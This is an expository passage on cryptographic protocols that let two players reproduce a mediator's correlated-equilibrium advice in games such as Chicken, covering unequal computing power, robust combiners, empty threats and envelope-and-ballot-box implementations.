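If one player is known to be able to invert a function that the other can't, the players can reach 10/3 in Chicken without public-key encryption. Two bounded players with only one-way functions can reach 3, and no more than that if the conjecture of Hubáček and colleagues is true. Unequal power can therefore raise the payoffs the players can reach, provided they know which of them is stronger. In this case the stronger player has to use its power even when it is honest.

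Cryptographers also distinguish between proofs and arguments. In a proof, even an unbounded prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement, while an argument guarantees this only against a bounded prover. The strong player should therefore give a proof when it has to show that it followed the rules. The weak player can give an argument, but it needs one with statistical secrecy, which keeps its secrets even from an unbounded verifier. Badrinarayanan, Patranabis and Sarkar, in *Statistical Security in Two-Party Computation Revisited*, report that arguments with statistical secrecy are possible in four messages and proofs with computational secrecy in five. Both constructions assume hash functions for which no bounded player can find two inputs with the same output.

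In 2020, Khurana and Mughees introduced the term one-sided statistical security for general two-party computations that are statistically secure against one named party and computationally secure against the other. Their protocol takes five messages if both parties get a result, and the possibly unbounded party gets its result after the fourth. If only that party gets a result, four messages are enough. Even two bounded parties need this many messages, so protection against an unbounded party requires no extra ones.

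The order in which the parties get their results matters. If only one party gets a result, and the other might be unbounded, four messages are not enough. A four-message protocol would let an unbounded party prove any statement of a very general kind in four messages without revealing anything else, which Jonathan Katz had shown to be impossible. The protocol of Dodis and colleagues also takes five messages, consistent with this limit, and its Preparer, which may be unbounded, learns its action before the Chooser does.

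Khurana and Mughees build their protocol on garbled circuits, which are encrypted versions of a computation that someone else can run without seeing the intermediate values. Normally the party that gets the result runs the circuit. But garbled circuits that are secure against an unbounded party are known only for a limited class of computations, so Khurana and Mughees have the possibly unbounded party encrypt the circuit and the bounded party run it. The bounded party then sends back the encrypted result. It enters its own data by a form of oblivious transfer that hides them even from an unbounded party. As with the Preparer and the Chooser, the strong party encrypts and the weak party works on what it can't read.

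A general protocol of this kind can also replace the long list that the Preparer needs when some action pairs are much more likely than others. Each player supplies random bits, and the computation combines them to draw a pair with the required probabilities. Khurana and Mughees rely on any one of three hard problems, including the Diffie–Hellman problem behind ElGamal and learning with errors, which means solving equations that contain small random errors. Badrinarayanan and colleagues use the same number of messages but need only simpler building blocks, a weak form of oblivious transfer and a commitment. Their protocol can therefore also rely on other problems, including some about maps between elliptic curves, and on the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is weaker than the one ElGamal uses. The Preparer needs only one of these problems to be too hard for the Chooser to solve.

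### When either player might be the stronger one

The players do not need to know exactly how strong each of them is. They need one player that is unlikely to be able to break the code. Let p₁ and p₂ be the independent probabilities that players 1 and 2 can break it. If player 1 prepares the list, its own strength makes no difference to its payoff. With the attack in which an unbounded Chooser picks its favourite pair, player 1 expects

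10/3 − 7p₂/3.

If p₁ is 60% and p₂ is 10%, player 1 should prepare, which gives it an expected payoff of 3.1. Player 2 would expect only about 1.93 if it prepared instead. The Preparer expects at least 3, the payoff from the fair lottery, if the smaller of the two probabilities is at most 1/7.

Sometimes the players can assign the roles themselves. Suppose both know that exactly one of them can break the code. Each can then infer the other's strength from its own. The weak player will refuse to prepare, because it would get 1 instead of the 3 it expects from the lottery. The strong player will agree to prepare, because it expects 10/3 from doing so, which is more than the lottery's 3.

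If the number of strong players is uncertain, both players want to be the Chooser. A weak player is safe in that role, and a strong player that passes for weak gets 5 in it instead of the 10/3 it would get as the Preparer. Its opponent then gets 1 instead of 10/3.

Testing doesn't solve the problem. A player can show that it is strong by breaking a code the other player made, but it can't show that it is weak, because a strong player can fail the test on purpose. In Chicken, a strong player also has no reason to pass. If the other player is probably weak, a strong player would only lose the Chooser's role by revealing its strength. If both probabilities are above 1/7, a strong player that reveals itself and offers to prepare is still too likely to face a strong Chooser, and would do better with the lottery.

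If exactly one player is strong and the players run the protocol twice, once in each direction, one of the two runs is certain to be secure. But they cannot combine the results so that one secure run is enough whichever player is strong. Such a combination would have to protect player 1 from an unbounded player 2 and player 2 from an unbounded player 1, and no exchange of ordinary messages can do both.

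### Why ordinary messages cannot protect both players

As the proof about Nash lotteries showed, talking links what two players privately know only through the messages, which both have seen. The good mediator's advice in Chicken is correlated in a way that nothing known to both players explains. Two players can therefore produce such advice by talking only if their messages contain more information than the advice itself, and an unbounded player can extract that extra information. This is true even if both follow every step honestly and only study the messages afterwards. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (Wang, Ishwar and Rane, 2014) shows that allowing small errors does not help. If the players can make a draw with errors as close to zero as they like, they can also make it exactly.

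The players may also have a device, such as an unreliable telephone line. If they follow the steps, each device either lets them produce every possible draw or adds nothing to what they can produce by talking alone. A public coin adds nothing, since both players see the same result. Combining several useless devices doesn't help either. A line that loses half of all messages without the sender knowing is enough for every draw, because it carries out Rabin's original oblivious transfer.

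### Combining several codes

Uncertainty about the codes is easier to deal with than uncertainty about the players. Suppose that player 1 can break ElGamal but not codes based on learning with errors, and player 2 can break codes based on learning with errors but not ElGamal. Player 1 can safely prepare the list with ElGamal, because player 2 can't read it and player 1 already has the secret key. Choosing the roles this way fails only if each player can break every code that the other could use.

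A Preparer that doesn't know which codes the Chooser can break may want to rely on two at once. A robust combiner makes this possible by turning several candidate schemes into one that is secure as long as enough of the candidates are. For ordinary encryption, the Preparer can encrypt a message with one scheme and then encrypt the result with another. *Folklore, Practice and Theory of Robust Combiners* shows that this double encryption is secure against an attacker who can encrypt messages of its own choice, as long as at least one of the two schemes is.

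In the protocol of Dodis and colleagues, this simple method would reveal the Chooser's selection, because the Chooser can refresh only the outer layer of encryption. The Preparer could remove that layer, find the inner ciphertext unchanged and recognise its position on the list.

The Preparer can instead split each action into two random numbers that add up to it, and encrypt each with a different scheme. The Chooser adds a random number to one part, subtracts the same number from the other, and refreshes both. Blindable encryption allows this, although the original protocol only adds zero. The Preparer then decrypts two new random numbers whose sum is its action, and learns nothing about the position. A Chooser that can break only one of the schemes sees a random number. Both schemes must add messages in the same way, for example by encrypting single bits and combining them by XOR. The players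 must also include the shifts in their proofs.

If the Chooser can break each of two codes with probability 1/4, a Preparer that relies on one of them expects 2.75 in Chicken, less than the lottery gives. If the Preparer splits its actions so that the Chooser must break both codes to read the list, and the two chances are independent, the Chooser can read it only with probability 1/16, and the Preparer expects about 3.19. The advantage is smaller if a Chooser that can break one code is more likely to be able to break the other, and disappears if it always can.

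Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, in *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives*, study the harder problem of combining whole protocols for oblivious transfer. They found a combiner for three candidates of which at least two are secure, but showed that no combiner of a certain natural type works for two candidates of which only one is secure. Meier, Przydatek and Wullschleger, in *Robuster Combiners for Oblivious Transfer*, explain what makes the difference by counting separately how many candidates protect each party. If α of n candidates protect the sender and β protect the receiver, a combiner is possible when

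α + β > n.

Splitting the Preparer's actions satisfies this condition. Both versions of the protocol protect the Chooser unconditionally and at least one protects the Preparer, so the sum is at least 3 for two candidates. If we know only that one of two candidates is secure, the sum may be only 2.

The proof that a sum of n is not enough uses two protocols without cryptography. In one, the sender hands over both items, so it never learns which one the receiver wanted. In the other, the receiver says which item it wants and the sender hands over only that one. Each protects one party perfectly and the other not at all. A combiner that made a secure protocol from these two would therefore create oblivious transfer without any cryptographic assumption.

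Meier and colleagues also construct a combiner that works even when no one knows how the failures are divided between senders and receivers. It relies on the players' ability to reverse the direction of oblivious transfer. Reversal helps if a scheme's flaw always exposes the same role, such as the sender, because each player can then take that role some of the time. But it doesn't help if the problem is one player's strength, because that player is strong in both roles.

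Players who fall back on a fair lottery can also combine several commitments for the coin toss. Suppose they have three schemes, at least two of which hide the value and at least two of which prevent the sender from changing it. The sender picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the value it wants to commit to. It commits to the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3, using a different scheme for each. A receiver that can read one of the commitments knows one point, but every possible value still fits some line through that point. A sender that can change one of the commitments can't move the other two points, which determine the line. This protects both players from an opponent that can break one scheme, but not from one that can break all three.

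## Would anyone carry out the punishment for cheating?

In the encryption protocol, a player who catches the other cheating holds the cheater to its minmax payoff. In Chicken this benefits the punisher, who gets 5 by daring because the cheater's best reply is to chicken out. But in some games the punishment hurts both players, and a cheater may expect the punisher to back down. If players carry out only punishments that are in their own interest, two bounded players can still get 10/3 each in Chicken, but in some other games they lose everything the mediator could have added.

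### A threat that costs the punisher 34 points

Hubáček and colleagues presented the following game in a talk.

| | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₀** | 9, 9 | −25, −25 | −25, −25 | −25, −25 |
| **a₁** | −25, −25 | 9, 10 | 10, 9 | −100, −100 |
| **a₂** | −25, −25 | −100, −100 | 9, 10 | 4, 9 |
| **a₃** | −25, −25 | 10, 3 | −100, −100 | 3, 4 |

Without a₀ and b₀, the best replies in this game would form a cycle, as in the 3×3 game where the Chooser's power hurt both players. The pair (a₀,b₀) is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player a payoff of 9.

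A mediator can improve on that. It draws (a₁,b₁), (a₁,b₂) and (a₂,b₂) with probability 104/315 each, and (a₂,b₃), (a₃,b₁) and (a₃,b₃) with probability 1/315 each. Player 1 then expects

104/315 · (9 + 10 + 9) + 1/315 · (4 + 10 + 3) ≈ 9.30,

and player 2 expects about 9.63. Neither gains by disobeying.

Suppose the players use the encryption protocol instead, and player 1 learns that its advice is a₃. It expects (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 from obeying, so it considers breaking off the protocol. Player 2 has threatened to respond by playing b₁, b₂ and b₃ with probability 1/3 each. Against that mixture, player 1 gets −27 from a₁, −29 from a₂ or a₃, and −25 from a₀. If player 1 plays a₀, its best response, player 2 also gets −25 by carrying out the threat, but both would get 9 if player 2 played b₀. Player 1 can work this out, so it may break off and play a₀, counting on player 2 to play b₀.

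A threat that a player would not carry out if tested is called an empty threat. Nash equilibrium permits such threats because it requires only that each player does as well as it can while the other sticks to its strategy, and if nobody cheats, the punishment is never carried out. Dodis and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their 2000 paper and announced a stronger theorem that avoids it for every "interesting" correlated equilibrium payoff. As the game above will show, such a theorem cannot cover every payoff that both players prefer to their Nash equilibria.

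### Rational play at every step

Sequential rationality requires a player's strategy to make sense at every point the conversation could reach, including points it never reaches when both players follow their strategies. The standard version is subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from each such point onwards.

This standard is too strict for bounded players. In the game where player 1 announces f(x) and player 2 wins by naming x, no efficient program finds x for more than a tiny share of the announcements. But Gradwohl and colleagues point out that for any single announcement, some short, fast program has the right x built in and prints it. No strategy available to a bounded player is therefore the best possible after every announcement, as the standard requires.

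Requiring good play only after nearly all announcements is too lenient. Gradwohl and colleagues show this by adding a special message, 0, to the game. If both players send 0, each gets 2. If only one does, each gets −2. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, as before. Suppose that both choose at random among the other messages, so that player 1 nearly always wins. This passes the lenient test because 0 is never sent. But player 2's plan to answer 0 with another message is an empty threat, since player 2 would do better to answer with 0. Player 1 would therefore do better to send 0, and both would get 2.

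Even ordinary Nash equilibrium fits cryptography badly. The computational version deals with lucky guesses by ignoring negligible average gains. But Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Equilibria* that this isn't enough if the payoff from breaking a code is so large that the average gain is not negligible, despite the tiny probability of success. They propose comparing a player's average payoff over m plays, where m is too small for such a lucky guess to show up. A deviation counts as an improvement only if its average is noticeably more likely to come out ahead than behind. This removes the problem of lucky guesses but does not exclude empty threats, because the comparison holds the other player's strategy fixed.

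### Defining the threat instead

Gradwohl and colleagues do not demand the best play everywhere. They define what an empty threat is and exclude only that. A player faces one if it could gain by deviating now, provided that neither player faces an empty threat afterwards. Because of that condition, the definition works backwards from the last message. Player i, about to move in round R, faces an ε-threat if it has an alternative move for which

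E[uᵢ(π)] > E[uᵢ(π′)] + ε

for every threat-free continuation π after the alternative and every threat-free continuation π′ after the prescribed move. A threat-free Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player ever faces such a threat.

This definition allows the failures on which cryptography depends. Player 2 plays badly when it fails to find x, but player 1 benefits from that failure, so the failure does not deter player 1 from anything. To deal with programs that have answers built in, Gradwohl and colleagues make each player choose its program before the game starts. For each key size, they also allow only programs that break the protocol with probability at most ε.

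They then replace the minmax punishment with a Nash equilibrium. Their protocol runs Blum's coin toss on ℓ bits at once, with player 1 making the commitment, and the result selects one of 2^ℓ Nash equilibria from an agreed list. If either player stops, or player 1 cannot open its commitment, both switch to the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the cheater. The punisher gains nothing by relenting, because its action in that equilibrium is a best reply to the cheater's.

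The proof covers every Nash lottery for which no other lottery over the same equilibria is better for both players. Without that restriction, player 1 might begin with an unexpected message that gives both players a chance to move to a better lottery, and player 2's threat to refuse would be empty. The fair lottery in Chicken meets the restriction because no Nash lottery gives the players a higher total than 6.

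### The test for credible advice

Hubáček and colleagues extended this kind of punishment to correlated equilibria outside the Nash lotteries. Let γ be a correlated equilibrium, and let Uᵢ(γ | a) be the payoff that player i expects after hearing the advice a. The equilibrium passes their test if

Uᵢ(γ | a) ≥ player i's payoff in its worst Nash equilibrium

for both players and every action a that the mediator might recommend. They prove that bounded players can reach a pair of payoffs by talking, without empty threats, only if some correlated equilibrium with those payoffs passes. If oblivious transfer is possible, passing is also enough. The players draw their advice with a secure protocol and punish a cheater with its worst Nash equilibrium.

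In Chicken, advice to play C is worth 5/2 and advice to play D is worth 5, while each player's worst Nash equilibrium gives 1, so the good mediator's advice passes the test. The worst Nash payoff there equals the minmax payoff, so the punishment in the original protocol was already credible. The version with payoffs of 15, 6, 21 and 0 also passes, because the worst advice is worth 10.5 and the worst Nash equilibrium gives 6. In the earlier 3×3 game, which passes too, the corresponding values are 1.5 and about −2.16.

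In the 4×4 game, the mediator's advice fails because some recommendations have a lower expected payoff than the worst Nash equilibrium, which gives 9. A player told to play a₃ or b₃ expects only 6.5. Player 1 is also told to play a₂ a third of the time, and then expects about 8.95.

Changing the probabilities doesn't help. Player 1 can get at most 9 from a₂, and gets that much only against b₂. If a₂ were worth 9, player 1 would be certain of facing b₂ and would switch to a₁ to get 10. So no equilibrium that passes can recommend a₂. Without a₂, player 2 can get at most 4 from b₃, which rules out b₃. Similar reasoning eliminates b₂, then a₁, b₁ and a₃. Only (a₀,b₀) remains, so players who make no empty threats get 9 each, the same as without communication.

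### How to build a game that fails

Hubáček and colleagues start from a smaller game where a mediator can give both players more than any Nash equilibrium does, but at least one piece of advice is disappointing. They then give each player one extra action. If both choose it, each gets t, and if only one does, each gets s.

In the game above, t is 9, which is more than the disappointing advice is worth (6.5) and less than player 1 expects from the mediator on average (9.30). The value of s is −25, slightly more than the −28.4 that each player would get in the smaller game's only Nash equilibrium. Either player would now switch from that equilibrium to its extra action, so it is no longer an equilibrium, and (a₀,b₀) is the only one left.

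The recipe in the published paper sets s above the value of the disappointing advice. That can't be right, because a player who heard this advice would switch to their extra action and get s for certain, so following the mediator's advice would no longer be an equilibrium. The numbers from the talk avoid this problem. Hubáček and colleagues state the theorem for every game size from four actions per player upwards.

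### Revealing everything

A player with disappointing advice can still avoid its consequences even if that player learns it last, when there is nothing left to break off. Suppose that player 2 learns its advice last and the advice is b₃. Just before the game, player 2 sends player 1 its complete record of the protocol, including its random numbers and its advice.

Player 1 now knows everything that player 2 knows. It can run player 2's program many times on that record to estimate how likely player 2 is to take each action, then choose a best reply. Player 2 has no private information left that could link its action to player 1's, so the players again have only public information. Hubáček and colleagues prove that if the players make no empty threats from then on, their play must approach a Nash lottery. No Nash lottery gives a player less than that player's worst Nash equilibrium, so in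 this game player 2 gets 9 instead of 6.5. The original plan works only if player 1 makes the empty threat to ignore the record.

This argument applies to any protocol, not only the one by Dodis and colleagues. It holds even under gradual release, in which the players disclose their results in small alternating steps so that neither can get far ahead and then quit. Gradual release protects the players only while the results are coming out, and a player who wants to reveal its record can wait until both have their full advice.

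A rule ending the conversation at the protocol's last step would prevent the extra message, but Hubáček and colleagues consider such a rule unrealistic. Their definition requires a protocol to remain stable when there is time left to talk. They leave open whether some other realistic model could exclude this deviation.

Deposits can make the threat of punishment credible. In the smart-contract protocol of Hubáček and Yeo, what happens to a player's deposit depends only on the other player's report, so reporting a cheater costs the reporter nothing. In the 4×4 game, the contract could announce (a₁,b₁) or (a₁,b₂) with equal probability, for an average of 9.5 each. A player could gain 1 point by deviating but would lose its deposit of 2. However, a false report also costs nothing, so a player could demand money for not making one. Hubáček and Yeo show that their protocol resists such extortion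 in a single game if every announced pair pays both players the same, assuming that courts can identify and fine the extortioner. Neither (a₁,b₁) nor (a₁,b₂) pays both players the same.

### If one player can break the code

The theorem of Hubáček and colleagues applies to two bounded players. When only one player is bounded, the only proved result is for Nash lotteries. Gradwohl and colleagues note that their protocol is secure against a player 1 with unlimited computing power, because no amount of computation lets player 1 change its commitment. Player 2 must be bounded, since it could otherwise read the commitment before replying. For other correlated equilibria, the conclusions below follow from the steps of the encryption protocol, not from a published theorem.

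Suppose first that the unbounded player is the Preparer. Every Preparer learns its advice first, and extra computing power adds nothing to that advantage, so an unbounded Preparer gains exactly as much from breaking off as a bounded one. If the equilibrium passes the test, the threat of the worst Nash equilibrium is enough to keep the Preparer from breaking off. The Chooser's checks also still work, so both players know when a punishment has begun.

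An unbounded Chooser knows both players' advice before the Preparer knows any, but it has little reason to stop, because it can pick any pair it likes. In Chicken, it gets 5 by continuing and at most 1 by stopping. In the 4×4 game, it can pick a pair containing a₁, play b₁ and get 10 if the Preparer obeys. The punishment for stopping is credible in Chicken but has no effect on this Chooser.

The argument about revealing everything is also weaker when the revealing player is unbounded. When the Preparer hears C in Chicken, the Chooser's ciphertext could have come from either of two positions. A bounded Chooser can produce a matching record only for the position it actually used, so its record is good evidence, but an unbounded Chooser can produce one for either position and claim to hold C or D. An unbounded Preparer can't lie like this, because each of its ciphertexts decrypts to only one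 message. But the proof by Hubáček and colleagues also has the listener run the other player's program, and a bounded listener can't do that if the program needs unlimited time. So it remains unproved that the test is necessary when one player is unbounded.

The Preparer also still has trouble telling a broken code from bad luck. Suppose that it thinks there is a 10% chance that the Chooser is unbounded and would always pick (C,D) in Chicken, an outcome that an honest Chooser produces a third of the time. One game that ends in (C,D) then raises the 10% only to

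0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/3) = 25%.

Reaching 90% takes four such games in a row, and by then the Preparer is about 9 points below what it expected from honest play.

The Preparer also cannot credibly punish on suspicion alone. If it hears C and dares anyway, a Chooser that picked (C,D) will not know that a punishment has begun and will dare as planned. Both will then get 0, whereas the Preparer would have got 1 by obeying. Punishing with a Nash equilibrium works only if both players know they have switched to it, so both must be able to see the cheating. After a run of bad results, the Preparer can refuse to prepare the list again, but it cannot punish the Chooser for the games already played.

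## How do envelopes and a ballot box replace the mediator?

Two players who can meet in one room can produce the mediator's advice with slips of paper, envelopes and a shuffling machine. Their computing power makes no difference, even if both can break every code. In Chicken, each player's expected payoff is 10/3, the same as with the good mediator.

### Chicken in thirteen operations

Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali describe the equipment in *Verifiably Secure Devices*. An envelope holds a single symbol. A super-envelope is slightly larger and holds up to five envelopes in a fixed order. Containers of the same size look identical, and nobody can see or change what is inside a container without opening it. The ballot box, like a bingo cage, takes in a few identical containers and returns them in a random order that nobody knows.

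The good mediator in Chicken picks (C,C), (C,D) or (D,C) with equal probability. The players can do the same as follows.

1. In full view of both players, one of them writes the six actions on slips of paper and seals each slip in its own envelope.
2. It seals each pair in a super-envelope, with player 1's action in front.
3. The ballot box shuffles the three super-envelopes.
4. The players keep the first one that comes out and destroy the other two unopened.
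5. They open the super-envelope they kept. Player 1 takes the front envelope and player 2 the back one, and then each reads its own in private.

That makes 6 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 13 operations, plus the two private readings. Either player can handle the paper, because the other watches every step.

Each player learns as much about the other's action from its own slip as it would from the mediator. The players must destroy the two rejected super-envelopes because anyone who looked inside them would know which pair was left.

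A list of n pairs takes 2n envelopes, n super-envelopes, one shuffle, n − 1 destructions and one opening, or 4n + 1 operations. For the 3×3 game with the cycle of best replies, the list has 36 pairs, so the players need 145 operations. They then get their full payoffs of 2.25 and 2.53, even if both are unbounded. (Izmalkov and colleagues never shuffle more than five containers at a time, to keep their own constructions practical, but the model works with any number.)

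### Why computing power does not help

Enough computation can recover the message from a ciphertext, but the outside of an envelope carries no trace of its contents. Before it reads its advice, player 1 has seen six slips go into envelopes, three identical super-envelopes go through a machine, and two of them go into the shredder. It sees the same events whichever pair survives, so unlimited computing power does not help it work out which one did. Lepinski and Micali (2005), in *The Security Power of the Ballot Box*, announced a general theorem of this kind, that players with ballots and a ballot box can evaluate any function securely "no matter how long they compute".

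The proof that unbounded players can reach only Nash lotteries by talking doesn't apply here, because two envelopes from the same super-envelope create a link that neither player has seen in full.

Following the procedure and then obeying the advice is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The definition does not need to allow for negligible gains from deviating, because there is no key to guess.

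Both players hold their envelopes before either reads its advice, so a player can refuse to continue only before it learns anything about the advice. Unlike the Preparer, who could be tempted to break off after reading disappointing advice, neither player has that temptation. In Chicken, a player who refused would give up an average payoff of 10/3 and get at most 1 if the other player punished it by daring.

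However, envelopes do not stop a player from revealing its advice. In the 4×4 game that Hubáček and colleagues used to study empty threats, if player 2 reads b₃, it can still do better by showing player 1 the slip, unless player 1 ignores it. The same could happen with a human mediator if the players could talk after hearing the advice.

### Mediators who need information from the players

A mediator who only gives advice needs nothing from the players, but an auctioneer needs their bids. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to them. *Perfect Implementation* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2010) compares two ways of running such an auction with sealed bids. If the auctioneer opens the bids in private, a winner who bid $1,000 and must pay $999 can't tell whether anyone really bid $999. If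 the auctioneer opens them in public, nobody has to trust the auctioneer, but everyone learns all the bids.

Izmalkov and colleagues replace the auctioneer with a verifiable mediator, who performs a prescribed series of public operations on sealed envelopes and never learns what they contain. Anyone in the room can check that the mediator performed each operation correctly.

For a very small problem, a table of envelopes is enough. Suppose two players each have a secret message, and the result depends on both. The mediator prepares one envelope for each combination of messages, with the result inside, and lays them out in rows and columns. Player 1 secretly moves the row for its message to the top, player 2 secretly moves the column for its message to the left, and the mediator opens the envelope in the top left corner. Two yes-or-no messages require four envelopes, but two 150-bit messages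 require 2³⁰⁰, more than there are particles in the universe.

A computer breaks a calculation into small steps instead of looking up the result in a table of this size. Four kinds of step are enough for any function with finitely many inputs and outputs. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. AND gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The third kind copies a bit, and the fourth produces a random bit. Izmalkov and colleagues show how to carry out all four on bits that stay sealed in envelopes.

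### Calculating with sealed envelopes

Five envelopes containing the numbers 1 to 5 represent each bit. The order 12345 stands for 0, and 12453 stands for 1. Each order is also a permutation, a rule for rearranging five things. 12345 changes nothing, while 12453 leaves 1 and 2 alone and sends 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 3.

The basic procedure finds the inverse of a sealed permutation, meaning the rule that undoes it. Suppose that the five secret envelopes contain 12453.

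1. The mediator publicly makes a second row of envelopes containing 12345 and places it below the secret row.
2. It seals each secret envelope in a super-envelope together with the one below it.
3. The ballot box shuffles the five super-envelopes. Suppose that it happens to swap the first two and leave the rest in place, which is the permutation 21345.
4. The mediator opens the super-envelopes and lays out the two rows again.
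5. It opens the top row, and everyone reads 21453.
6. It rearranges the bottom row, still sealed, in the way that would put the top row in the order 12345.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row before the shuffle (secret) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Bottom row before the shuffle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Top row after the shuffle (opened) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Bottom row after the shuffle (sealed) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
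| Bottom row after rearranging (sealed) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom row now contains 12534, which sends 4 back to 3, 5 back to 4 and 3 back to 5. The procedure is like sorting a list of names and telephone numbers by number instead of by name. The pairs stay together, so the result is the same however the box shuffles them.

The players have seen only 21453. The box is equally likely to produce any of the 120 possible orders, whatever the secret is. If the secret had been 12345, a different shuffle would have produced 21453, also with probability 1/120. So the players learn nothing about the secret from the order they see.

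The whole procedure takes 14 operations. (*Perfect Implementation* counts making five envelopes as a single operation, and likewise opening them. The count for Chicken above treats each envelope separately.)

The same trick multiplies two sealed permutations, which means applying one and then the other. The mediator inverts the first, pairs its envelopes with those of the second, shuffles the pairs, opens the inverted row and rearranges the other row to match. This takes 27 operations. Each procedure uses up the envelopes it starts from, so the mediator also has to copy permutations. To copy one, the mediator inverts it, pairs the result with two new rows of 12345, and rearranges both new rows, which takes 30 operations.

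To get from permutations to logic, Izmalkov and colleagues use two identities that David Barrington published in 1986. The one for NOT is

NOT(a) = 12354 · a · 12435.

These products have to be read from left to right. *Perfect Implementation* defines them in the opposite order, but the identities don't hold in that order. If a is 0, its permutation changes nothing, and the two outer permutations combine into 12453, which stands for 1. If a is 1, all three cancel out to 12345.

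AND exploits the fact that the order of two rearrangements can matter. The mediator first relabels b to get b′, for which 1 is 25341 instead of 12453 and 0 is still 12345. It then computes

a · b′ · a⁻¹ · b′⁻¹.

If a is 0, then a and its inverse do nothing, and b′ and its inverse cancel. If b is 0, the two a terms cancel. So the result is 12345 unless both bits are 1. In that case, a moves the numbers 3, 4 and 5, while b′ moves 1, 2 and 5. Because both move the 5, the terms don't cancel, and the product is 14352. A final relabelling that swaps 2 and 3 turns this into 12453, which stands for 1, and leaves 12345 unchanged.

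| Procedure | Operations | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Random bit | 7 | Shuffle a sealed 0 and a sealed 1, and keep one |
| Inverse | 14 | Sort a new row by the secret one |
| Product | 27 | One inverse and one more sorting |
| Copy | 30 | One inverse and a sorting of two new rows |
| NOT | 56 | Two products with fixed permutations |
| AND | 309 | Two copies, two inverses, eight products and five fixed permutations |

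A calculation with c steps therefore takes at most 309c operations. Suppose two people want to find out whether they would both like to go on a date, but if only one says yes, the other should not find out. They can do this by computing a single AND of their answers. A person who says no gets the result 0 whatever the other said, and so learns nothing about the other's answer. At ten seconds per operation, the AND takes at most a little over 50 minutes.

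The general method can also replace a long list of action pairs. If the probabilities in Chicken have 20 binary digits, the list can have about a million lines and require about four million operations. Instead, the mediator can produce 20 sealed random bits and compare the number they form with two fixed thresholds. Numbers below the lower threshold mean (D,C), numbers between the two mean (C,C), and all others mean (C,D). Each player's action then depends on only one of the comparisons. The random bits, a copy of each, and about forty ANDs and ORs take fewer than 20,000 operations in total.

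Shuffling three super-envelopes gives each pair a probability of exactly 1/3, which random bits can't do. With ten bits, the players can get no closer than 341/1024 for two of the pairs and 342/1024 for the third. As long as (C,C) is not the most likely pair, both players still do best by obeying, and their payoffs differ from 10/3 by less than 0.003.

### What a perfect implementation preserves

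Izmalkov and colleagues call such a procedure a perfect implementation of the mediator. The definition has three requirements:

- For every message that a player could send to a trusted mediator, there is exactly one matching choice in the envelope procedure, and it leads to the same results.
- Any group of players that pools its knowledge learns exactly what it would have learned with the mediator.
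- The number of operations grows only in proportion to the length of the calculation. For messages of k bits, it is at most 309c + 5k.

Dodis and colleagues prove only that some equilibrium of the game with conversation has the right payoffs. The game can have other equilibria too, and the conversation gives the players opportunities that a mediator would not.

*Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design* (Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski, 2005) uses an example to show that one bit of communication can change a game. Player 1 knows which of two equally likely situations the players are in, and player 2 does not. In one situation, each gets 2 if player 1 chooses U and player 2 chooses L. In the other, each gets 1 if they choose D and R respectively. Every other outcome gives both players 0. If they can only send their choices to a mediator, player 2 chooses L in the best equilibrium,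 and each expects 1. If player 1 could send player 2 a single bit, they could match their choices to the situation and expect 1.5 each.

These players would welcome the extra bit, but if they were bidders in an auction, the seller might lose from it. Forbidding them to discuss their situation isn't enough, because a player can hide a message in any choice that is supposed to be random. Izmalkov and colleagues point out that a player who may pick any of the 120 orders of five envelopes can pass on six bits. In *Perfect Implementation*, the players hand in their envelopes at the start and then only watch.

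Players can still hand in nonsense, such as 22233 or 54321, so the mediator checks every bit, which takes 151 operations. It first inverts the envelopes and opens the resulting row, which reveals the repeated numbers in 22233. To catch 54321, it makes two copies, applies NOT to one, shuffles the two and opens both. A genuine bit always gives 12345 and 12453, in a random order that hides which bit it was. Any other result exposes only the player who handed it in. With n players, the total is at most 309c + 151nk operations, so the couple who want to check each other's answers need up to 611.

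### A game in which a stray coin toss matters

When the mediator inverts a permutation, everyone sees a random order such as 21453. This order reveals nothing about the secret, but the players can use it as a public coin. *Verifiably Secure Devices* illustrates the possible consequences with a game whose payoff table has Chicken in one corner.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
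|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 100, 0 | −∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ |
| **Player 1: B** | −∞, −∞ | 0, 100 | −∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ |
| **Player 1: C** | −∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Player 1: D** | −∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The players sit in separate rooms and cannot talk. The rest of the world wants them to stay in the Chicken corner, so a mediator gives them the usual advice, which gives each an average payoff of 10/3. They would much rather toss a coin between (A,A) and (B,B). Both are Nash equilibria, and the toss would give each player an average payoff of 50.

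The players need only one random bit that both can see, and the mediator's advice doesn't provide it. After hearing C, player 1 doesn't know whether player 2 heard C or D. Any plan that used the advice to play (A,A) sometimes and (B,B) at other times would sometimes cause a mismatch, which is infinitely bad.

Suppose the players draw their advice with the procedure from 2005, in which someone publicly opens five shuffled envelopes. The players can then ignore their advice and play (A,A) after half of the 120 possible orders and (B,B) after the other half. Izmalkov and colleagues compare such leftover randomness to the pollution that comes with producing energy.

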